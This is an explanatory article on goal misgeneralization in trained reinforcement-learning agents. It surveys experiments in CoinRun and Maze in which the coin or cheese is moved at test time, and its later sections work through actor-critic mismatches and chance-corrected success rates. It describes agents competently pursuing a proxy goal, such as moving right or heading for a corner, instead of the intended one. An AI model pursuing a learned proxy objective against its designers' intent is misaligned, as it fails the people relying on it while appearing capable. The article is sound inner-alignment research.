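# Moving the goal object at test time: telling pursuit of a target from positional habits in trained agents

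## What does moving the object at test time reveal?

The moved-object test is an experiment on artificial agents that have learned a task by trial and error. Researchers train an agent in game levels where the object that earns the reward is always in the same part of the level, such as a coin at the far right. Then they run the trained agent in levels where the coin is somewhere else and record where the agent goes. If it goes to the coin, it learned to pursue the coin (target pursuit). If it runs past the coin to the far right, it learned a positional habit. The two look the same during training because the coin is always at the far right.

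### Agents, rewards and levels

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns from rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, which in the games below is a small picture of the screen, then takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and here it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network over a very large number of rounds of play, called episodes, so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

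The designer writes the reward function, which sets the reward for each step. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical one for a small maze. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step, up to a limit of 200 steps. The penalty gives shorter routes to the goal a higher total reward. Many designers get the same effect by discounting, which multiplies a reward arriving t steps into the episode by γᵗ, where γ is a number just below 1. The agent's total for an episode is its return. Training raises the average return without checking how the policy achieves it.

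A level is one instance of a game, with its own layout, starting point and object position. Researchers used to train and score agents in the same levels, so an agent could do well by memorising them. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* compared this to testing a model on its own training data.

Procedural generation removes the shortcut because an algorithm builds each level from a random number, the seed, and a new seed gives a new level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to measure how much variety an agent needs. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level every episode, which came to about two million levels. They scored every agent on levels it had never played. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels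 than on the ones they had trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

### CoinRun and Maze

The game in that experiment was CoinRun, which Cobbe, Klimov and their co-authors built for the purpose. The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin is at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles stand between them and kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character dies, collects the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin.

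CoinRun later became the first of sixteen games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) designed on the same principle in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In the Procgen version, the dangers are saws, pacing enemies and chasms. The generator varies the number and type of the platform sections, the crates and the obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the same end of the level.

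Maze, another Procgen game, has simpler rules. The player is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right through a maze to find the only piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The original game places the cheese at random, so its location is not tied to a fixed spot. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training maze, so that reaching the corner also meant reaching the cheese. They did not need to make such a change to CoinRun for training, and only had to place the coin at random for the test.

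### Why one reward fits several goals

In the maze where the cheese is always in the top-right corner, one reward function could give 1 when the mouse steps on the cheese, and another could give 1 when it steps on the top-right square. These are the same square in every training maze, so the two functions give the same reward for every possible step, and every policy has the same return under both. Swapping one function for the other during training would not change the algorithm's updates. Adding more mazes does not distinguish the two functions if the cheese is in the top-right corner of those mazes too.

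This problem can arise even when the reward is written correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of CoinRun, where the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin, as the designer intended, but can still learn to go to the end of the level instead.

Sometimes the training data contain evidence of which goal is rewarded, but it makes no difference to which policy training selects. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and a reward that depends only on the lamp. The delay between the press and the reward shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But training selects policies by their behaviour, and a policy that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight. CoinRun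 resembles the lamp example more than the maze, because the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin at the end, not for moving right. An agent disposed to move right still reaches the coin and gets the reward.

There are usually more than two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues point out that heading for a tall, left-facing wall would also explain success in CoinRun, because the coin always lay next to one. The goal a network learns depends partly on its inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of the network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others, and partly on chance, such as its random initial weights. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that depend on simpler features or give reward more often than the intended goal.

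Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call such a stand-in a proxy goal, meaning a reward function whose optimal behaviour is similar to the intended goal's in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. The moved-object test uses levels in which an agent that follows the proxy goal fails to earn its reward.

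### A five-by-five example

In a hypothetical five-by-five grid, a wall fills the middle column except for its bottom square. In training, the mouse always starts in the bottom-left corner and the cheese always lies in the top-right corner. Three policies succeed. The cheese policy takes the shortest path to the cheese. The corner policy takes the shortest path to the top-right corner. The route policy plays back a memorised sequence, four moves right and then four moves up, whatever is on the screen.

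All three reach the cheese on the eighth move. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, each has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so no training score distinguishes them. They behave differently when something is moved.

| Policy | Cheese moves to the top-left corner | Start moves two squares up, cheese stays |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese policy | Reaches the cheese in 4 moves | Reaches the cheese in 10 moves |
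| Corner policy | Walks 8 moves to the empty top-right corner | Reaches the cheese in 10 moves |
| Route policy | Walks 8 moves to the empty top-right corner | Bumps into the wall and ends up stuck in the left half |

Moving the cheese distinguishes the cheese policy from the corner policy, but only a new starting point distinguishes the corner policy from the route policy. In procedurally generated games, every training episode has a new layout, so an agent that memorises a sequence of moves already fails during training. The cheese policy and the corner policy both succeed in training, which is why the test focuses on moving the object.

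Langosco and colleagues used simulated walks instead of trained agents to illustrate the same cases on a 20 by 20 grid. After the goal had moved, one walk took the shortest path to its old position. Another, representing a memorised route, started somewhere new and stepped at random until it crossed the old path, which it then followed.

A small-grid test can also change too much at once. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a 2026 work on interpretable policies, uses a grid task called DistShift. In training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and a patch of lava never moves. The test levels place the goal at random and also vary the lava. If an agent scores badly on them, we can't tell from the score alone whether it walked to the old corner or mishandled lava in an unfamiliar place.

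### Two ways to fail

The table shows both kinds of failure that this literature distinguishes. When the cheese moves, the corner policy gets through the gap as well as before but ends up in the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues define as an agent earning low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward function. When the start moves, the route policy can no longer get anywhere, which is a capability failure.

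Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in one agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and took repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still. Mikulik (2019) had already concluded in *2-D Robustness* that, for some systems, we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

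Neither definition requires the network to contain anything like a desire. Shah and colleagues ask whether the behaviour is consistent with a goal, meaning that an observer can describe it as doing well at some task, and they accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Without that condition, an agent that cannot reach the moved cheese might count as pursuing the wrong goal.

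### A frozen policy

Researchers freeze the trained network's weights during the test, so the test measures what the agent learned in training. An earlier benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games allowed agents a million steps of further practice on the test levels. Under those rules, a mouse that headed for the corner would find nothing there, training would start to change its policy, and the final score would mix what it had learned before with how fast it could learn again. With frozen weights, the reward is recorded but does not change the policy. The agents of Langosco and colleagues also had no memory from one step to the next, so a mouse that reached the empty corner could not use that discovery even later in the same episode.

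### Where the test came from

Cobbe and colleagues did not design CoinRun to test which goal an agent pursues. They drew the training and test levels from the same distribution, so the coin was at the far right in both. A high test score shows that an agent can cope with new platforms and enemies, but not whether it pursues the coin or the far right, since either would earn that score.

The idea of designing tests to separate these explanations came from research on inner alignment, or whether the goal a system learns matches its training objective. Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposed training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives diverge to see whether it competently pursues a proxy. The same year, Hubinger sketched a maze experiment in which an agent would learn to reach the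 end of small mazes, marked by a green arrow, and then face a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else.

In that sketch the end of the maze was the intended goal and the arrow was the proxy, the reverse of the cheese experiment. So walking to the arrow counts as failure for Hubinger, while walking to the cheese counts as success for Langosco and colleagues. The test records where the agent went, but whether that was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger with the idea behind their maze experiment, which they ran alongside one in CoinRun. In both games the trained agents mostly headed for the place where the object had been during training.

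## What did trained agents do when the coin and the cheese were moved?

In CoinRun, the trained agent ran to the right end of the level, usually past the coin. In Maze, the mouse went to the top-right corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues first posted these results in May 2021 and presented them at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2022. Other groups have since found the same pattern with new training runs, a different algorithm and newly built games.

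The habit is harder to identify. An agent that ends up at the far right might be heading for a place, keeping to a direction, or looking for the wall that marks the end of the level. Further experiments distinguish some of these possibilities, with different results for the two games.

### How Langosco and colleagues trained the agents

The agents received each game as a small colour picture, which a convolutional network turned into an action. The network applied the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter that responded to a coin on the right would also respond to one on the left. In principle, the network could therefore detect the coin in positions where it had never appeared.

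The network had two outputs. The first, called the actor, gives a probability for each possible action, and this is the policy. The second, called the critic, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current situation onwards. Langosco and colleagues trained both with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that compares what happened after an action with what the critic had predicted. In its simplest form the comparison is

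δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step, V(s) is the critic's estimate before the step, V(s′) is its estimate afterwards, and γ is the discount factor, here 0.999. If δ is positive, things went better than predicted and training makes the action more likely in similar situations. If δ is negative, training makes it less likely. PPO limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

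The critic only matters during training. Once the researchers freeze the network, the actor alone chooses the actions, so the actor's and critic's outputs can disagree without anything correcting them.

Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The number of levels was far more than the 16,000 at which Cobbe, Klimov and their co-authors still measured a performance gap between familiar and new levels.

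### The coin

In training, the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin at the right end of the level. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent did sometimes get the coin, but *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, June 2021), an online account of the same project, describes the agent as running or jumping into it by accident on its way right. The behaviour was the same across several training runs with different random starting weights, so it was not specific to one network.

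A lack of skill does not explain the missed coins, because the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles all the way to the end. Cobbe and colleagues had also designed CoinRun to be easy enough for existing algorithms to learn a near-optimal policy for every level, given enough levels and training time. Langosco and colleagues counted the episodes in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end.

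The researchers also worked out how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it, and their agent missed it somewhat less often than that. The coin may still have attracted the agent weakly, although the difference could have other causes.

jbkjr and Langosco also tried the test on a CoinRun agent that they had not trained. Jacob Hilton and others had published it in 2020, together with tools for inspecting what the network responds to. On ordinary levels those tools suggested that the network attached value to the coin, which made it a good candidate for an agent that would follow a moved coin. It behaved like the others. When it did not hit the coin by accident, it went past it to the end of the level.

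Hilton replied that the CoinRun agent was "best described as trying to get to the end of the level". He also pointed out that the test changed more than the coin's position for his team's agent, which had learned the original CoinRun. The test levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different because it lacks some grey squares in the top-left of the picture.

### The cheese

For the Maze test, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, as in the original game. The mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been in every training maze.

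These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. If the cheese lies down a side passage, the mouse has to leave the route to the corner to get it and can't head for both at once. It also can't reach the corner by always moving up or right, because the direct route often leads left or down for a while. The mouse that reached the empty corner had solved the maze, so a general breakdown of its abilities is an unlikely explanation.

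Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later examined the same family of fifteen networks, which Langosco and colleagues had trained. The first was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner square, the second with it somewhere in the top-right two-by-two block, and so on up to fifteen by fifteen. Mini and colleagues found that the first two networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five region, but networks with larger training regions sometimes did.

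When the cheese's position was fixed or nearly fixed during training, cheese placed outside the area around the corner at test time did not draw the mouse away from its usual destination. This supports the original result and makes it more precise.

### New runs and new games

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in 2022 with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a different network. They trained ten agents from different random starting points and scored them over 1,000 episodes. They also built a version of the game where they could set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length. The coin then dropped until it landed on something solid.

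Agents trained with the coin only at the end of the level reached the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Videos show one such agent dodging monsters and obstacles, reaching the far right and staying there until the episode times out with no reward.

Shah and colleagues' most useful addition was a test with an invisible coin that still gave its reward on contact. The agents earned nearly the same average reward as when they could see the coin. If they had been guided by seeing it, hiding it would have lowered their score. Shah and colleagues concluded that the agents got their rewards by hitting the coin at random while moving towards the end. This is stronger evidence than watching an agent run past a few coins, because it also covers the episodes in which the agent collected the coin.

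The replication also weakens the explanation that agents failed to return for the coin because they lacked memory. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory, so an agent at the empty end of a level could not know that it had just passed a coin. Shah and colleagues used a network that carries information from one step to the next, so their agents could in principle have remembered the coin and gone back, but they didn't. Memory alone would not have taught them to go back, since no training episode had rewarded turning around at the end of a level.

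Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a new *CoinRun* agent as a baseline for their own method, using the same number of levels and steps as the original. It collected the coin in 59 per cent of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more often than a rule that always moves right. In one level the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it. In another, monsters stood between the agent and the rest of the level, and the agent stayed on the left without taking the coin, although it could have reached the coin before the monsters came near and ended the level safely.

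In 2025 Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the experiment from the Procgen games to three small grid games they wrote themselves. In one of these, *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner instead of the top-right. The agent received the maze as a 15 by 15 grid of yes/no values, not as an image. When the cheese was always or very nearly always in the corner during training, the agent did well on levels with the cheese there and badly on levels with it elsewhere. On those other levels it still scored highly when measured on reaching the corner.

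In a game where the network receives the exact contents of every square, an agent can't miss the moved object because of poor image quality. That remains a possible explanation for the Procgen agents, which see the object as only a few pixels across in a blurry image.

### Was the CoinRun habit a place, a direction or a landmark?

The basic test shows only that the agent follows something other than the coin. CoinRun shows the agent only the part of the level around its character, so an agent without memory cannot directly tell how far along it is. It would have to recognise the end of the level by something visible there, most likely the tall wall beside the coin. In this game, a habit of going to a particular place is therefore nearly the same as a habit of going to a landmark.

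With a solid end wall, an agent that seeks the wall and an agent that simply moves right both finish pressed against it. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable, so that the character could walk through it. The explanations predict different behaviour:

| What the agent follows | Solid end wall | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
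| The end wall | Runs to the wall and stays there | Stops at the wall, or comes back to it after passing through |
| The direction "right" | Runs to the wall and pushes against it | Passes through and keeps going |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. If it had an independent 3 per cent chance of stopping each time, the probability of 114 passes in a row would be 0.97¹¹⁴, or about 3 per cent. So the true rate of stopping was probably below 3 per cent.

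This is good evidence that the actor was not heading for the wall. The evidence for a rightward goal is weaker, because training had reinforced the same action that the agent took in the test. The coin stood next to the wall and touching the coin ended the episode, so the last move of a successful episode would usually have been a step or jump to the right, in front of the wall. The agent was never rewarded for waiting at the wall and never saw what lay beyond it.

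An agent with a habit of pressing "right" unless an obstacle requires another action would behave the same way as one that aims to get as far right as possible. The difference may not matter much for this experiment, because Langosco and colleagues define the goal by the behaviour, and both descriptions fit that behaviour.

In every CoinRun level the character starts at the left, so moving right also means moving away from the starting wall. As a further check, a mirrored level that starts on the right and ends on the left would show whether the agent still moves right or heads for open ground, though the reversed scenery would also be unfamiliar to the network.

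### The critic learned something else

The critic provides further evidence of what the network had learned, because researchers can check its numerical estimate for any image. Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

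In training, a good critic's value estimate should rise somewhat towards the end of a level. With γ = 0.999, a coin worth 10 that is 500 steps away has a present value of 10 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.1, while a coin one step away is worth almost 10. An agent near the end has also survived most of the dangers. The error was that the estimate stayed high at the end when no coin was there, and did not rise when a coin the agent could have collected within a few steps appeared in the middle of a level.

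To see what the critic was responding to, they computed how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In the resulting maps, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They treat these maps with caution because it is often hard to tell whether a highlighted region raises or lowers the estimate, and they allow that the coin might still have had some influence. jbkjr and Langosco were similarly unsure in 2021. After following the critic's estimate through a single test episode, they thought it plausible that the estimate reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly to the approaching right-hand wall. The comparison of 950 images is stronger evidence than the single episode because it averages over many situations.

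The permeable wall then revealed a mismatch between the critic and the actor. In a typical test episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, but the agent walked on through the wall. An agent that acted on the critic's estimates would have stayed at the wall or returned to it. The actor's choices followed a direction instead of the landmark that the critic's estimates favoured. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's habit a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the critic was already wrong about the coin and the actor did not match the critic either.

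The actor and critic were two outputs of one network, trained together on the same experience, but they learned different stand-ins for the coin because they had different tasks. The actor had to choose a good action for each picture, which in CoinRun is nearly always some way of moving right. The critic had to predict how much reward was coming, which depends on the distance to the end, and the wall is a clear sign of that distance. Neither shortcut hurt performance as long as the coin stayed beside the wall.

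Researchers who used the critic's estimates to find out what the agent was pursuing would have been wrong about its behaviour at the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that the conflict between actor and critic could itself cause failures. Even if a critic had learned to value the coin correctly, the actor might still have learned to move right.

None of these tests rules out the possibility that the network did not recognise the moved coin as a coin. Hilton's team had identified internal features in their published agent, one of which clearly responded to coins on ordinary levels. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, several features responded to coins mixed with saws or coloured ground, but none responded only to coins. They thought the network's detection of coins might depend on the surroundings.

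Hilton suggested instead that the coin feature might still have existed but dropped out of the analysis, which selects the features that matter most on the levels it is given. Either way, the agent did not pursue the coin. It may have failed to detect the coin, or detected it without this affecting its choice of action. The invisible-coin test can't distinguish these possibilities because it gives the same result in both cases.

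### Did the mouse really go to the corner?

In 2021 jbkjr and Langosco suggested that in both games the network had replaced the reward with something simple in terms of its own actions, "move as far right as possible" in CoinRun and a similar rule in Maze. A commenter on the post, adamShimi, objected that navigating to the top-right corner in Maze seems much more complex than always moving right. In the published version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun actor's habit as a direction and the Maze habit as a location.

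Some mazes are smaller than the full 25 by 25 grid, and the game pads the rest of the image, so the corner of the maze is not always at the same point in the image. The network must therefore have found the corner from the layout of the maze. It is unclear whether it had learned the corner itself or a feature of the routes that usually lead there.

A later experiment tested the network that Mini and colleagues had studied most closely, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five block. The experiment removed the cheese and all the inner walls from the maze. It then placed the mouse on every square in turn and recorded the probability that the network gave to each action, rather than following the mouse on single runs. Subtracting the probability of left from that of right, and of down from that of up, gives an arrow for each square that shows the direction in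 which the mouse would tend to move.

Before cheese was added, the arrows pointed to the top-right corner only near the other edges and corners of the maze. In the middle, their directions looked more or less arbitrary. If the network had a clear aim of reaching that corner, they should have pointed there from everywhere, since nothing stood in the way. When cheese was added in the top-right corner, the arrows in many squares that had shown no clear direction now pointed decisively towards it. Cheese placed elsewhere again influenced only the squares around it.

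So this network does not fit the simplest account of the Maze habit, that the mouse heads for a fixed destination from any starting point. The walls and edges of the maze seem to help guide it. Mini and colleagues found other signs of this in ordinary mazes. When no cheese was nearby, the same network followed the route towards the top right but stopped short of the corner square, and in some mazes it went neither to the cheese nor to the corner.

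They also found that opening a passage to the extreme top-right square increased the network's attraction to that corner. They recorded the network's internal activity in a maze with such a passage, subtracted its activity in the unaltered maze, and added the difference back while the network was running. In the maze they illustrate, the mouse went all the way into the corner. Across 100 mazes, adding the difference raised the probability of choosing the path to the corner at the point where the paths to the corner and the cheese split. Subtracting it did not lower that probability, so the difference does not simply control how strongly the network is drawn to the corner.

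The empty-maze result may not apply to the founding experiment. It comes from a single network whose cheese position varied over 25 squares in training, so its target was never a single corner square. A network trained with the cheese always in the corner square might head for a more precise location.

An empty maze is also very different from the corridors in which the network learned. In a corridor the mouse rarely has more than two or three directions to choose from, while in an open field it has four on nearly every square and no walls to guide it. Arbitrary arrows in the middle of the field could mean that the network never had a destination, or that it had one but could not navigate to it without walls. The cheese in the corner counts somewhat against the second explanation, because it restored the direction of the arrows in many squares while the field stayed just as open.

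## Which new positions are informative, and what is the chance level?

Moving the goal object does not always distinguish pursuit of the object from a positional habit. If the cheese in a maze is moved onto the mouse's route to the corner where the cheese used to be, the mouse will collect it whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner. A success rate over random positions includes such levels, so it can overstate how often the agent pursued the object. Researchers can exclude these levels, or estimate how many objects the agent would have collected by accident and compare its score with that.

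### Three places for the cheese

The five-by-five grid with a wall down its middle column shows the difference. M is the mouse's start, * is the cheese, # is a wall, and x is the corner where the cheese was during training.

```
In the corner     On the path      Off the path

. . # . *         . . # . x        * . # . x
. . # . .         . . # . .        . . # . .
. . # . .         . . # . .        . . # . .
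. . # . .         . . # . .        . . # . .
M . . . .         M . * . .        M . . . .
```

When the cheese is in the corner, the cheese policy and the corner policy both reach it on the eighth move. When it is in the gap under the wall, both collect it on the second move, because every route to the corner goes through the gap. Only the off-path position distinguishes the two policies, because with the cheese there, the cheese policy goes straight up while the corner policy leaves through the gap.

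Some positions are only partly informative. If the cheese lies halfway up the fourth column, three of the five equally short routes from the gap to the corner cross its square. A corner policy that picks among the five routes at random collects the cheese three times in five without pursuing it.

### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues formally define which levels can expose a proxy goal. In their definition, θ is a level, R is the intended goal (reach the cheese) and R′ is the proxy goal (reach the corner). V_R(π, θ) is the average return of policy π in level θ when R sets the rewards. In slightly simplified notation, Best(R, θ) is the set of policies with the highest V_R in θ, and Best_C(R, θ) is the set whose V_R is within C of the highest.

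- A level is **non-distinguishing** if Best(R′, θ) ⊆ Best(R, θ). Every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at getting the cheese.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if Best(R′, θ) ⊄ Best_C(R, θ). At least one policy that is best at reaching the corner falls more than C short of the best possible cheese score.

With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the cheese policy earns 0.9³ = 0.729 in the off-path grid. A policy that walks to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so the level is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.729.

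The paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", because one such policy is enough. Another policy could walk to the corner in eight moves, then turn round and fetch the cheese on move 20, for a return of about 0.14. It reaches the corner just as well, but a test that recorded only whether the mouse got the cheese would count it as a success.

With C = 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. A larger C leaves some levels in neither, because following the proxy goal there hurts performance only slightly. In another of the group's games, a mouse needs keys to open chests, and only the chests earn reward. A mouse that overvalues keys may take only a few extra steps before it opens the chests.

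Whether the on-path grid is distinguishing depends on whether collecting the cheese ends the episode, as it does in *Cheese in the Corner*. If the cheese blocks the only route to the corner, no policy can get there, so all policies are equally good at the proxy goal, including one that never moves. That policy gets no cheese, so the level counts as distinguishing. If the episode continued after the pickup, the shortest route to the corner would also be the fastest way to the cheese, and the same level would be non-distinguishing.

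A trained mouse with a positional habit is unlikely to stand still in front of the gap. It has never met cheese on its way to the corner, so it will probably keep walking and collect the cheese. A level can therefore be distinguishing by the formal definition and still give no evidence, because the definition covers what some proxy-following policy could do, while a researcher reading a test score needs to know what this mouse would do.

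In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simpler rule, counting a level as distinguishing whenever the cheese is not in the corner. Their test levels are 13-by-13 grids in which each square has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall, and the cheese can land on any open square. The cheese will be in the old corner by chance in about one level in 169. In others it will lie on the mouse's way there, so even a mouse that always heads for the corner should score a little above zero.

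### The decision square

In the Procgen mazes, researchers can identify exactly which levels are uninformative. These mazes have no loops, so the mouse has one direct route to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. The two routes usually start out the same and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the route to the corner, the routes never split, so the maze has no decision square and the level is uninformative.

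Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the network once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five block. They excluded that block because they wanted to study new positions and because cheese there would probably be only a few steps from the decision square. That left 5,239 mazes, so almost half of the random placements were of no use for their question.

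*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an online analysis of one internal channel of a maze network, uses the same filter. It looks at mazes with the mouse already on the decision square, of which a maze has at most one. Starting the mouse there helps because a mouse that gets lost before reaching the square never faces the choice, so its run gives no evidence about its goal.

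The filter does not remove every accident. An agent that chooses its actions with some randomness can stray into a side passage and find the cheese there, especially if the passage is short. Mini and colleagues measured this tendency for another purpose, to see how well they could steer the network to a chosen square. They removed the cheese from 100 mazes and calculated, for each square, how strongly the network already tended to go there:

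P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here the direct route to the square takes t steps, and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the network chooses the correct action at step i. P is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which makes long and short routes comparable, but it is not the chance of arriving. On a ten-step route with a probability of 0.9 at each step, P is 0.9, while the chance that the mouse walks the whole route without an error is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

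Even without cheese, P was higher for squares near the route from the bottom-left to the top-right corner. The chance level of a test therefore depends on where the researchers put the object.

Decision squares work less well in other games. The random walls in *Cheese in the Corner* leave many loops and open areas, so several equally good routes may lead to the corner, some across the cheese and some around it. CoinRun levels mostly run in one direction, and whether the agent touches a coin can depend on whether it happens to be jumping, so researchers have to estimate how often it touches the coin by accident.

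### Coins collected by accident

Armstrong and colleagues' standard CoinRun agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of its 50,000 test levels. That figure alone does not show that the agent pursued the coin more often than not.

The trained agent was compared with a crude policy that does not respond to the screen and switches at random between three actions: move right, move right while jumping, and move right and down. This policy collected the coin in 55.50 per cent of the levels. Most of the trained agent's successes could therefore have come from moving right through levels where the coin lay along the way.

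Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which a policy that cannot see the coin would touch it. They also scored a different outcome, the share of test levels in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, counting deaths and stalls separately. Armstrong and colleagues reported the share of levels in which the agent gets the coin, so dying and reaching the end without the coin both count as failures.

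For these reasons the two sets of scores are not comparable. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their result is "quite different" from the earlier one, and they report that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the difference in baseline and considered their scoring method reasonable. The 40.87 per cent left after subtracting 59.13 from 100 includes levels where the agent died, so it is not the rate of goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it.

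### A correction for accidents

A simple calculation turns the two percentages into an estimate of genuine pursuit. It resembles the correction that examiners apply to multiple-choice tests, where some right answers are lucky guesses. Let r be the observed success rate, q the rate at which an agent that ignores the coin would collect it, and p the share of levels in which the agent pursues the coin. If pursuit always succeeds, the agent collects the coin in all of those levels and in a fraction q of the others:

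r = p + (1 − p)q

Solving for p gives

p = (r − q) / (1 − q)

With r = 0.5913 and q = 0.5550, p is 0.0363 / 0.4450, or about 8 per cent. On these assumptions, the agent pursued the coin in roughly one level in twelve, although it collected the coin in about three in five.

The figure of 8 per cent is an illustration, and Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate it. It rests on three assumptions:

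- The agent either pursues the coin throughout a level or ignores it throughout. A weak attraction that sometimes bends its path does not fit this description.
- Pursuit always succeeds. If a coin-seeking agent could get the coin in only 90 per cent of the levels, p would be 0.0363 / (0.90 − 0.555), or about 11 per cent.
- When the trained agent ignores the coin, it collects it exactly as often as the crude policy does.

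Chance variation in the sample of levels cannot explain the gap of 3.63 percentage points. For a success rate near 57 per cent over 50,000 levels, the standard error is about 0.22 points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.22² + 0.22²), or about 0.31 points, and the gap is more than eleven times that. If sampling error were the only source of uncertainty, p would lie between roughly 7 and 9.5 per cent.

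The assumption that both policies touch coins by accident equally often is much weaker. The crude policy runs into monsters, falls into lava and gets stuck, so it may never reach a coin further on. The trained agent has learned to avoid these dangers, so it covers more ground and should touch more coins even if it ignores them. Armstrong and colleagues think this plausibly explains the whole gap, and their observation that the agent continued right past the coin supports this explanation.

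A small difference in the accident rate is enough to remove the apparent pursuit:

| Accident rate q of an equally skilled agent that ignores the coin | Estimated pursuit p |
|---|---|
| 55.50% (the crude policy's rate) | 8.2% |
| 57% | 5.0% |
| 58% | 2.7% |
| 59.13% | 0% |

More test levels would reduce the sampling error but would not show which row applies. The crude policy's accident rate could also be higher than a skilled agent's true rate, because a skilled agent may jump over a hazard and miss a coin that a clumsier one would have touched. That would raise p.

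### A baseline with the same skills

The accident rate should therefore be measured with an agent as competent as the one under test, and the simplest choice is the same agent. Shah and colleagues did this in their replication of the CoinRun experiment, which was separate from Langosco and colleagues' baseline. They hid the coin from their own trained agents, and the average reward barely changed. An agent tested this way dodges monsters as well as before, so any difference in its score comes from seeing the coin.

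One weakness of this baseline is that hiding the object also changes what the agent sees. An agent that has always seen a coin at the end of a level may behave oddly there without one. Researchers could check this by comparing the agent's movements with and without the coin, up to the point where it would come into view. Those movements should match apart from random variation.

The method of choosing actions also has to match. The agent can either sample each action from the network's probabilities or always take the most probable one (greedy choice). Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, evaluated the same trained networks both ways on ordinary levels of eight Procgen games, where the objects had not been moved.

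Scores depended heavily on whether the agent sampled its actions or chose them greedily. In Miner, a digging game, a policy that pressed buttons at random had an average return of 1.17. The same trained network scored 5.93 with sampling, far above chance, and 0.60 with greedy choice, below chance. In CoinRun, sampling gave 5.72 and greedy choice 3.57. Greedy choice did better in some other games, such as Fruitbot, so no fixed adjustment converts one kind of score into the other.

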